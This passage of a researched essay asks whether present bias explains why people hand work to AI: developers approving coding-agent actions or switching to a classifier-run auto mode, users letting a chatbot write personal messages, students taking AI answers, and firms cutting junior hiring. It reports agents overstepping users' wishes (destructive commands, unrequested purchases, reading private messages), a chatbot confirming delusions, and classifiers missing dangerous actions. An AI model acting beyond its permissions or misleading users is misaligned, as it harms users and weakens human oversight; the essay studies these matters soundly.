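Tiredness and learning explain this decline better than present bias does. If every prompt takes the same effort to read, a person with a constant β has as much reason to skip the first as the fiftieth. Someone who has seen fifty harmless prompts, however, can reasonably expect the next one to be harmless. The testers were also working outside their own codebases, so even a person with no present bias had little to lose by approving a destructive command. Developers may review commands more carefully on their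 own projects, although testers who know they are being evaluated might also be more careful than usual.

Surveys suggest that inattention is common in real work too. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, about a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth approved requests by default. One interviewee said that with three hours to deliver a piece of work, he would read nothing, test whether the result worked and ship it. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure, and that permission systems should not treat these approvals as lasting preferences.

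Ignorance of the risks does not seem to be the main reason developers approve agents' actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review.

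Developers who know the danger and still skip the prompt in front of them may be present-biased, or they may have weighed the danger and judged it too small to justify reading the prompt. As with the insurance manager, present bias changes the decision only if the saved effort is worth somewhat less than the expected harm, and nobody has measured either for permission prompts.

### Whether the handover is simply a good choice

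If the classifier catches more dangerous actions than the user does, handing over review saves effort now and reduces harm later, so a person without present bias (β = 1) would do so as readily as anyone else.

Results from real use support this. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. At the severity level that includes deleting rows from a live database, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. However, users chose their own mode rather than being assigned one at random, so auto mode users may already have had safer projects or habits. The sample also contained only flagged sessions, and an AI model graded the harm.

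The independent developer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that automatic review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results. He also reports that, according to Anthropic staff, almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. These employees know the system best, but they are hardly neutral.

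The argument is weaker for a careful reviewer. In March Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. Anthropic conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action by hand. The company has since strengthened the classifier, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

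The comparison also takes users' current habits as given. If present bias is one reason people click through prompts, it has helped to lower the standard the classifier has to beat. A developer who means to read every prompt but doesn't may sensibly prefer a machine that does better than they actually do. For a sophisticated developer, handing control to auto mode can even be a remedy for present bias, because it can work as a commitment device. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending private code to an outside destination, so a hurried user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

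The harm from automatic approval is real, but how soon it occurs varies. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and automatic approval had contributed to the problem in 80 of them. The count doesn't measure how often automatic approval leads to harm, because it excludes sessions in which nothing went wrong. A deleted file may also harm the developer the same afternoon, whereas the experiments on present bias over work compared the same day with later days, so it is unclear whether β applies to a loss an hour away. It applies more naturally to a leaked password that someone exploits months later.

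Developers may also be careless because the harm would fall on their employer or its customers. Competition could explain why Anthropic offers auto mode. OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, also has an automatic review mode, and Anthropic reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). Those customers may have been more productive anyway, but a company that kept interrupting its users would still risk losing them.

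### What remains of human review

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who rely on automation lose the skills they need to supervise it. They draw on an irony of automation that Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over. Claude Code creates this situation when it returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, because the user then has to judge the unusual cases after a long stretch without practice.

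Still, a developer who approved 97% of permission prompts, many without reading them, was getting little practice from them. The testers' attention got worse with repetition. Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on research into other kinds of automation and AI use, so it is still unknown how much skill a developer loses by giving up the prompts.

Human refusals also helped Anthropic check the classifier, because the 52 real cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards. If people see fewer actions in advance, they will refuse fewer, and the classifier's developers will have to rely more on later reports, invented cases and the judgement of other AI models. Errors that both the classifier and those models miss could then go unnoticed for longer.

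People may still exercise control over broader decisions. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it changes any code, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do and 20% of those on how to do it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that oversight changes form rather than disappearing, but it relies on Anthropic's February study, so it adds no independent evidence.

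Rejecting a plan gives developers control over the direction of the work, but it is a weaker safeguard against dangerous actions, because an agent can choose a destructive command while carrying out a good plan. Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Many rejected plans may only have needed revision.

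Present bias could explain why developers read plans more closely than permission prompts. A bad plan wastes the developer's own time almost immediately, so even a strongly present-biased person has reason to read it, while a dangerous command is rare and may do its harm later. But a person without present bias would also read plans more closely, because plans need correcting far more often.

This coarser control may not last either. When a plan is ready, the first option Claude Code usually offers is to approve it and continue in auto mode, according to Anthropic's documentation. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. Anthropic's February study counted such questions as an important kind of oversight, and found that on complex tasks the agent stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

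### How to detect a preference reversal

To show that present bias plays a part, researchers would need a record of what developers wanted before a task and what they did during it. The available data on settings are weak evidence against present bias. In August Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks already switched off. Those users chose before any prompt appeared, when a present-biased person should still have been planning to be careful. But they were about to start work, so relief from the prompts was close enough that present bias could still have influenced the choice. Overall, 62% of users had at some point either switched off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That click removes both the current prompt and later ones like it, so it could reflect a lasting preference or a moment's impatience.

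The closest thing to a preference reversal comes from an experiment with people who do not work in software. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Beforehand, participants said whether the assistant should do such things automatically, only after asking, or never. One group of 35 also set standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

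This group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules and "never" for only 16. The assistant asked 56 times to do something unrequested that the participant had earlier said it should never do, and participants approved it 24 times. Nearly half of the group did this at least once. Their rules gave them little protection, and they blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than people who had set no rules and approved or refused every action individually.

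Yan notes that participants may have reconsidered once they saw the particular case. For example, the earlier question about spending was about an optional extra of unstated price, while one of the later requests was for $12 travel insurance. The incentives also fit present bias poorly. Allowing and refusing each took one click, so approval saved no effort, and nobody received the insurance or the lounge pass. The shortage of "never" rules could reflect naivety, but such rules also had a drawback, since they blocked 11 actions that the assigned tasks required.

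Yan describes permission as partly a "commitment-design problem", because a rule restrains people only if it settles the decision in advance. An "ask" rule leaves the decision to the person at the moment when present bias would affect it.

Claude Code could provide a better test. When a user works in manual mode, the prompt for a shell command can include an option to approve the command and switch the session to auto mode. The test would look at developers who deliberately set manual mode as their default and then switch mid-task. A single switch is weak evidence of present bias, because the developer may have learned that the task is safe or that the classifier works well. But someone who had learned that the classifier works well would probably change the default too. A naive present-biased developer would keep the default, start the next session in manual mode intending to stay there,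 and switch again.

An experiment could separate the two explanations further. Researchers could offer developers a switch to auto mode at the same point in a task, starting immediately for some and the next day for others. Both groups would have learned the same things about the agent, but only the first would get immediate relief from permission prompts. If many more people accepted the immediate switch, and the work on both days carried similar risks, present bias would be a likely cause.

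Researchers could also let developers lock themselves out of auto mode for a week. Administrators can already disable it for a whole organisation. Developers who wanted the lock even though their colleagues could still use auto mode would probably be guarding against their own later choices.

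## Leaning on AI for personal decisions and learning

People also hand AI systems decisions outside work, such as what to write to an ex-partner or how to solve a homework problem. These uses are a cleaner test of present bias than coding agents, because the person who saves the effort usually also bears any later harm and seldom has a rival who gains if they don't use AI.

### Regret about messages written by AI

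*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both this paper and the earlier *Gradual Disempowerment*. *Who's in Charge?* defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not true to their own values, or act against those values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered in this sense.

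A single transcript rarely reveals what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects. It takes three forms:

- Reality distortion potential, for example when Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot.
- Value judgement distortion potential, when a user asks Claude to decide what is right or whether someone is a good person.
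- Action distortion potential, when a user leaves decisions or actions that depend on personal values to Claude.

The researchers rated each form as none, mild, moderate or severe. For action distortion, a user who asks whether to send a message now but keeps the decision is rated mild. Regularly delegating significant but isolated decisions is moderate, and delegating many decisions across different areas of life is severe. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one rated the rest. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

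Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any form appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. When users delegated actions, they most often had Claude write complete messages for them. They usually came back for instructions at each new decision without handing over larger decisions over time, although a substantial number of conversations escalated.

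Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.018% of conversations that users had acted against their own values. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached to romantic interests, relatives or ex-partners. Many regretted it immediately, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

The remark about intuition is the better evidence of present bias, because it suggests that the user had doubts before sending the message and set them aside. Having Claude write an awkward message brings immediate relief, and the discomfort of having sent someone else's words comes later. But these messages often led to rejection, blocking or a worse quarrel. A user who regrets a message because it was badly received has learned something new, so the regret may only show that they had trusted Claude's advice too much. The number of such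 cases is also uncertain, because the method could detect regret only if the user expressed it later in the same conversation.

Another group of conversations looks more like a preference reversal. The users in it were severely dependent on Claude and asked it what to do before almost every action. According to the group's summary, they kept returning compulsively despite saying they intended to act independently. Naive present bias predicts that people will make a plan like this and repeatedly drop it. However, an AI model wrote the summary, nobody counted how many users behaved this way, and some of them were in such distress that they might have abandoned any plan.

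### What the approval ratings mean

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, in any of the three forms, received a thumbs up more often than average. Conversations in which users had acted against their values received one much less often than average. The second result adds little, since Sharma and colleagues identified these conversations partly by users' expressions of regret.

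They offer two readings of the high ratings. What users like in the short term may conflict with what is good for them in the long term, or people may have "a robust human desire to defer". Present bias fits only the first reading. The ratings can't distinguish between the two, because users give them while the benefit of the help is fresh. A second rating from the same person a week later would be more informative.

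Some users may also give high ratings because they don't realise that Claude has misled them. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs received above-average ratings, and most of these users still expressed belief in them rather than regret.

Relying on AI could also produce a lasting wish to defer to it. In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) propose that people who depend on AI eventually experience the dependence as a preference, which they call "preference inversion", but they have not tested this. If the idea is right, asking people afterwards how they feel about their reliance on AI would miss the problem, because by then they would approve of it. Their earlier choices would be better evidence.

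The ratings also matter because AI companies use such human judgements in training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training, on 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers. Choosing the answers that the model scored highest neither reduced the share of disempowering answers nor raised it much, so training with this model would do little to discourage such answers and would not strongly encourage them.

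### Overestimating what AI saves

People may also hand over tasks because they think AI saves more time than it does. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 participants in total. The tasks were small, such as adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medallist or writing a thank-you message. In one study, some participants predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and others did the tasks.

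Participants expected the chatbot to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5. They were good at predicting how long they would take alone (99 seconds, against an actual 94), but they expected tasks with the chatbot to take 43 seconds when they actually took 86. More than half of that time was spent writing the prompt. On the easiest tasks, the chatbot made people slower. Participants also overestimated how much mental effort it would save, predicting a reduction of 0.90 points on a seven-point scale when the actual reduction was 0.62. The chatbot was GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and people had to type into a chat window to use it, so a faster or better integrated assistant might save more.

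These errors are evidence of mistaken beliefs, and a little experience did not correct them. In another of the studies, participants who had to use the chatbot for their first two tasks chose it for 44.5% of later ones, compared with 27.7% among those who had done the first two alone. The chatbot group was also less likely to agree that working alone was faster. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that inertia could explain why this group kept using the chatbot.

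Mistaken beliefs can make present bias more harmful. Suppose the insurance manager, with a β of 0.7, considers a step that will gain her 5 now and lose her 10 later. If she knew this, she would refuse. If she thinks the gain is 8, she accepts and ends up 5 worse off, which is more than the maximum of 3 when she judges the gain correctly. Without present bias, she would have refused even with the wrong estimate.

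One result from Yu and colleagues resembles a preference reversal. Participants who said in advance how they would prefer to do the tasks chose AI for 33% of them. Participants who had to do the tasks, with a chatbot just below the answer box, used it for 47%. On the easier tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%. Naive, present-biased people would produce this kind of gap. But the two figures come from separate samples, and some participants used the chatbot only to check an answer or out of curiosity. Letting a machine add two numbers also has no obvious later downside.

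People can be wrong about why they want help, too. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of email scenarios and asked which email they would rather have AI draft. The 16 scenarios varied in urgency, the effort of writing a reply, the importance of the sender and the type of email. Across 750 choices, effort was the only statistically significant predictor (a correlation of 0.60 with how strongly people preferred help), while urgency had a correlation of about zero. Yet participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, narrowly ahead of effort (average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18), so Lai and colleagues overstate the result when they call it a complete inversion.

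Effort is immediate, so this result is compatible with present bias. But someone without present bias (β = 1) would also want help with the most laborious emails, and the study did not compare choices made in advance with choices made later. The result also suggests a problem with commitment devices, because a person who wrongly believes that they delegate only under time pressure may set a limit that applies on the wrong occasions.

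### Worse performance without help

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested what happens when people lose AI help. In three experiments, they randomly assigned 1,222 people to work through a series of problems with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar. They then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The table shows the results for those three problems, after exclusions. Cohen's d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Values around 0.2 are usually considered small, and values around 0.5 medium.

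| Experiment | People recruited | Solved: AI group and control group | Skipped: AI group and control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 354 | 57% and 74% (d = −0.45) | 20% and 11% (d = 0.27) |
| Fractions, with a test of skill first | 667 | 71% and 77% (d = −0.20) | 10% and 7% (d = 0.10) |
| Reading comprehension | 201 | 76% and 89% (d = −0.42) | 8% and 1% (d = 0.42) |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants in the AI group could meet this threshold by copying the AI system's answers. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone's skill beforehand. The difference in solved problems shrank by more than half, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that people perform worse is therefore better than the evidence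 that they give up sooner.

How people used the AI system seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers directly. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The groups had similar scores at the start, but people chose how to use the AI system, so some other difference between them could explain the gap.

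These experiments show that AI help has a downside, but they don't show that people are biased towards accepting it. Participants did not know when they would lose the AI system, and their pay did not depend on correct answers, so taking the answers was reasonable even for someone with no present bias. They also took the final test within minutes of losing the AI system, so the experiments don't show whether the effect would last until the next day.

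Liu and colleagues suggest that when AI finishes tasks in seconds, unaided work starts to feel slower and harder, which makes the next handover more attractive. For the insurance manager, the immediate gain G would then grow with every step. Even with a β of 1, she might hand over types of claim she would once have kept. She would become dependent through habit, as in Huang and Vishnoi's model.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied the price of AI help. Participants used five logical clues to put six objects in order, first alone, then for 20 minutes with or without AI help, and then alone again. Each solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents. Each request for help revealed one object's position and cost either 0.1 or 0.18 points, so even the more expensive help cost less than 3 cents. After exclusions, 124 people remained.

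People with cheap help asked for it 6.67 times on average, compared with 3.33 times for those with expensive help. Between the first and last stages, the number of objects correctly placed per minute rose by 1.32 with cheap help, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.95 with none. We would expect this order if easy help slows learning, but the evidence is weak. The difference in requests, and the difference in improvement between cheap help and none, passed only a lenient statistical test (p < 0.10, one-sided). In the last stage, the three groups were equally accurate, but the group that had earlier had cheap help was slower.

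People without present bias also buy less of something when its price rises, so the study can't show whether present bias affected the requests. Its most useful result for designing a limit is the correlation between working alone for longer before asking for help and improving more. The number of requests did not predict improvement once Wu and colleagues had accounted for initial ability. If working alone first causes the improvement, a limit that delays help would protect learning better than one that caps the number of requests.

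### Refusing answers in advance

Students tend to reject direct answers from an AI tutor when asked about them hypothetically. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), only 3.0% of 330 students wanted the tutor to provide the correct answer directly, and more than half said it should never do so.

In *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails*, Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025) gave 885 students on an introductory programming course an AI tutor that offered explanations but no code, along with a "See Solution" button that removed this restriction. Half the students clicked the button for at least one of three problems, and 14% clicked it for all three.

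These were different students from those in the survey, so the contrast does not show that anyone changed their mind. Clicking was not always a lapse either, since the instructors had told students they were welcome to use the button, and some did so to check their work or because they were stuck. Others blamed themselves. One admitted to having "just got lazy", and another wrote "don't give us the option to be lazy". The second student was asking for a commitment device, although making the request in a questionnaire did not commit them to anything.

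The timing of the clicks is weak evidence against present bias. If present bias made students both put off their work and take the easy answer, those who started late should have clicked more. But about half of the students who started on the day of the deadline used the button, a similar share to most other start days. The share was lower, at 35%, among students who started on the first full day, but there were only 54 of them.

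### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have offered people a binding limit on their own AI use and recorded whether they wanted it. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) came closest, asking 50 survey participants to agree not to use AI. Suspected AI use was zero among those asked to pledge and 8% in a comparison group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The pledge was not binding, and it served the researchers' purposes more than any plan the participants had for themselves.

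Other researchers impose the limits themselves. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), supervisors monitored one group of students to make sure they did not use AI. *Conditions of AI Engagement in Learning* (Abel et al., 2026) describes a trial, registered in August, that randomly assigns participants to different conditions of AI help. Such trials can show how a limit affects learning, but not whether people would choose one.

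Some people would probably choose to limit their own use of AI if they could. *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment* (Bisin and Hyndman, 2019) found robust demand among students for self-imposed deadlines. In *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing* (Acland and Chow, 2025), about a quarter of the players studied used voluntary limits on their playing time.

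An experiment on AI help could use a tutor like the one Kapoor and colleagues built. Students would first try a problem for five minutes to learn how hard it was. They would then choose between hints and full solutions for a session three days later. They would choose again when the session began, and a random draw would decide which choice counted, giving them a reason to answer honestly both times. The session would take place in a supervised room so that students limited to hints could not get solutions from another chatbot.

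At the time of the first choice, the researchers would also offer a lock that removed full solutions from the later session whatever the draw. They would vary its price, from a small payment for accepting it to a small charge. The rival explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Choice three days ahead | Choice on the day | Would pay for the lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solutions are a good trade, or the student is merely impatient | Solutions | Solutions | No |
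| Mistaken beliefs about what solutions save | Solutions | Solutions | No |
| Competition with classmates | Solutions | Solutions | Only if it also binds classmates |
| Naive present bias | Hints | Solutions | No |
| Sophisticated present bias | Hints | Solutions | Yes |

To identify mistaken beliefs, the researchers could tell a random half of the students how much time solutions save and how much they reduce later performance. Students who had chosen solutions only because they were misinformed would then choose hints on both occasions. Grading everyone against a fixed standard, rather than against each other, would remove most of the competition.

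Some students would change their minds for unrelated reasons, such as a bad night's sleep, so the test is whether more of them switch from hints to solutions than the other way. If 10% switched to solutions and 5% to hints, a study would need about 470 students to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Kapoor and colleagues had nearly twice as many.

Personal messages need a different test, because the recipient's reaction affects how much the user regrets having a chatbot write them. The chatbot could offer to hold a message it wrote until the next morning, then ask the user before sending it whether they wished they had written it themselves. Any regret at that point could not come from a bad reply. The user might still have thought of something new overnight, so the strongest evidence of present bias would come from people who repeatedly regretted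 these messages, resolved to write the next one themselves, and then asked the chatbot again.

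## Companies that stop hiring and training junior staff

People who rely on AI can lose skills through lack of practice, but a company can lose a skill even if none of its staff do, because experienced staff eventually leave and the company may have trained no one to replace them. In many professions, beginners learn by doing routine work, such as summarising documents or writing simple code. A company that gives this work to an AI system saves the beginners' wages immediately, but some years later it has fewer people who can check the system's work or take over from it.

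The loss can take a long time to appear. Suppose a company has 100 experienced employees, 10% of them leave each year, and a beginner needs five years to become experienced. The company normally hires enough beginners to replace everyone who leaves. If it stops, the number of experienced employees stays at 100 for about five years, because the beginners it has already hired are still finishing their training and replacing those who leave. After ten years, it has 59 experienced employees. If it starts hiring beginners again then, the first of them will be ready in year 15, when only 35 of the earlier employees remain. It could recruit experienced people from other companies instead, unless those companies had stopped training too.

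### Evidence on entry-level jobs

The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, an American payroll company. First published in August 2025 and updated a year later, it ranks occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how far language models could take over their tasks. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three fifths grew by about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. In July 2025 the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Companies had mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

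Part of the gap may not be due to AI. For example, occupations more exposed to AI also employ more graduates. Among companies that ADP had served since 2018, young people's employment growth was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. The difference shrank to 9 points when Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for the share of graduates in each occupation. When they also accounted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points and no longer statistically significant. However, they point out that AI could be a reason why employment grew less in occupations with more graduates, since language models are good at what people learn from textbooks.

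In *Looking for the Ladder*, Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) attribute the fall in junior hiring to rising interest rates. Job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the US Federal Reserve began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT came out. They add that any hiring freeze automatically shrinks the youngest age group. In an occupation with equal numbers of people at every age from 22 to 65, a year without hiring or layoffs removes a quarter of those aged 22 to 25, while the older groups stay level as younger colleagues age into them. A ProMarket analysis of Swedish job advertisements found similar timing, with vacancies starting to fall right after the central bank's first rate rise in April 2022. The further fall in exposed occupations after ChatGPT was not clearly different from zero.

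Interest rates explain the start of the decline better than its continuation. The American gap was still widening in June 2026, long after rates had peaked, and accounting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed it. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) found, using US government records, that early-career employment in the most exposed industries fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Changes in monetary policy might explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

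The strongest evidence that AI itself reduces junior hiring concerns Copilot, a coding assistant that GitHub launched for large companies in January 2023. Large companies find it easiest to buy new software when an existing contract comes up for review, and GitHub had set its review dates before Copilot existed. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) therefore compares 5,414 companies whose reviews happened to fall at different times. A year after their review, companies were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than those still waiting for theirs, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical staff.

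From this, Raymond and Dillon calculate that Copilot cut technical hiring by 29%, from about 55 people a quarter to 39, at companies whose review led them to adopt it early. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones held steady and departures did not rise. They attribute at least half of the general fall in technical hiring after 2022 to wider economic conditions. Dillon works for Microsoft, which profits from Copilot, but a finding that Copilot reduces junior hiring is unlikely to help Microsoft sell it. The data end in June 2025, when Copilot mostly suggested code and answered questions, so agents that complete whole tasks may have a larger effect.

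Other researchers find no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard saw the same decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether employers encouraged the use of AI (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *AI Economic Indicators*, 2026). *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found that unemployment among American graduates aged 22 to 25 did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, even counting those who wanted a job but were not searching for one.

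These results are compatible with the Copilot study. The drop in hiring that Raymond and Dillon found is less than 0.2% of a company's workforce per quarter, which is easy to miss in broader figures. The unemployment rate also leaves out graduates who take other jobs and so don't learn software engineering. The number of people entering the profession matters more to the supply of future experts than the unemployment rate does.

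In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German companies. The managers expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, more for beginners than for experienced staff. Rost and Stephany asked a random half of them to imagine standardised tasks and the other half to imagine tasks requiring judgement. Managers who imagined tasks requiring judgement were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, and considered human oversight slightly more important. But people often acquire judgement by doing standardised tasks. A company that automates only those tasks may therefore run short of people for the work it wanted people to keep doing.

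### Companies that reversed course

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to sort incoming calls. The bank expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week, but they increased, according to The Market Online's *'Not redundant'* (2025). The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* describes managers offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. By 21 August the bank had agreed to keep the jobs and conceded that it "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", according to *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025).

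A mistaken belief explains the bank's case better than present bias does. The trouble came within weeks, and a better forecast of the number of calls would have prevented it. The bank could also recover quickly because the people who knew the work were still available. A company that stops hiring beginners does not get a warning this early.

Ford came closer to the delayed loss. Over three years it hired 350 veteran engineers because its automated quality checks were falling short (Quartz, 2026). Many of its most experienced engineers had left before Ford could use their knowledge, though apparently not because AI had replaced them. The recruits, some of them former employees, now train junior staff and reprogram the AI tools (Fortune, 2026). A Ford vice president said the company had wrongly believed that giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product.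 This was again a mistaken belief, and Ford could correct it because the company and its suppliers had trained enough engineers in earlier decades.

Some companies seem to anticipate the problem. IBM introduced an AI system that handled about 94% of requests to its human resources department, then announced plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, according to another Quartz article (2026).

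### Whether companies neglect the future in general

Economists call it short-termism when a company gives up a larger later profit to report a better result now. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 finance executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). Of these executives, 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project for the same reason, even if this sacrificed some value.

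Such frank answers count slightly against present bias. The executives were describing a hypothetical quarter, with no target to meet that day. A naive present-biased executive would have predicted that they would protect the investment, and then cut it when the quarter came. A sophisticated one might have foreseen the cut, but most of the reasons executives gave concerned their credibility with investors and their own reputations, which are reasons to meet the target even for someone with no present bias (β = 1).

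Stephen Terry's *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (2023) found that companies that just meet analysts' profit forecasts have slower growth in research spending, and that managers who just miss the forecasts earn less. In a model fitted to these data, the pressure to meet forecasts slows economic growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year and lowers welfare by about 1%. The managers in the model respond rationally to the profit targets, which help investors restrain managers who would otherwise spend company money for their own benefit.

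Steven Kaplan (2018), in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, finds little evidence for short-termism. Critics have complained of it since about 1980, so he argues that the damage should have shown up by now. Yet American corporate profits were near record levels. An effect as small as Terry's would be hard to see in such figures, so both may be right. Neither measured the training of junior staff, and high profits wouldn't show whether a company still had people who could work without its AI systems.

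### Why a company might stop training with β = 1

A manager who cuts trainee posts gets credit for the savings the same year. In the example of the 100 experienced employees, the manager would have to stay for more than five years to see any harm. Managers seem to respond to the timing of their own rewards. In *Equity Vesting and Investment*, Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen (2017) found that research spending grows more slowly when more of a chief executive's shares are about to vest, which frees the executive to sell them.

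Even an owner who never leaves may have good reason not to train people who could take their skills elsewhere. Economists call this a training externality, because companies that did not pay for the training get part of the benefit. Suppose a beginner costs 60 in wages and supervision during training but does routine work worth 45. Once trained, the person will be worth 100 more than their pay to their employer, which is equally likely to be this company or a competitor. The company spends a net 15 and expects to get 50 back, so it trains the beginner.

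Then an AI system becomes able to do the routine work for almost nothing. Training now costs the full 60 for an expected return of 50, so the company stops, although the industry would still gain 40 from each person trained. This happens even though nobody in the example discounts the future. Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo (2025) describe a similar problem in *Training in the Age of AI*. Apprentices have traditionally done simple work in exchange for training, and AI makes that work less valuable. In principle, beginners could accept lower wages instead, but many could not afford to, and minimum wages limit how far pay can fall.

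Present bias would have to be strong to have the same effect. A company certain of keeping the person would weigh a cost of 60 now against a return of 100 later, and would refuse to train them only if its β were below 0.6. Cerrone and colleagues found little or no present bias over money. With the risk of losing the person, a β of 0.95 would reduce the expected return from 50 to 47.5, which would change the decision only if training was barely worthwhile.

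The Copilot study offers some evidence that poaching is only part of the explanation. Companies that adopted Copilot hired about 13% fewer experienced software engineers from outside but filled as many such posts from within. They seem to value people who know their own systems, and a competitor gains less by hiring away someone whose knowledge is specific to another company. These companies have more reason to train than the example suggests, so if they still cut junior hiring, managers' incentives or mistaken beliefs are more likely explanations.

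Stopping could also turn out to be a good business decision. If AI systems soon match experienced staff, a company that kept training would have paid for skills it no longer needed. A company that stopped would then depend completely on those systems, and its competitors might too. It would keep the savings on trainees, while everyone would share the loss of human control that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

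### Remedies

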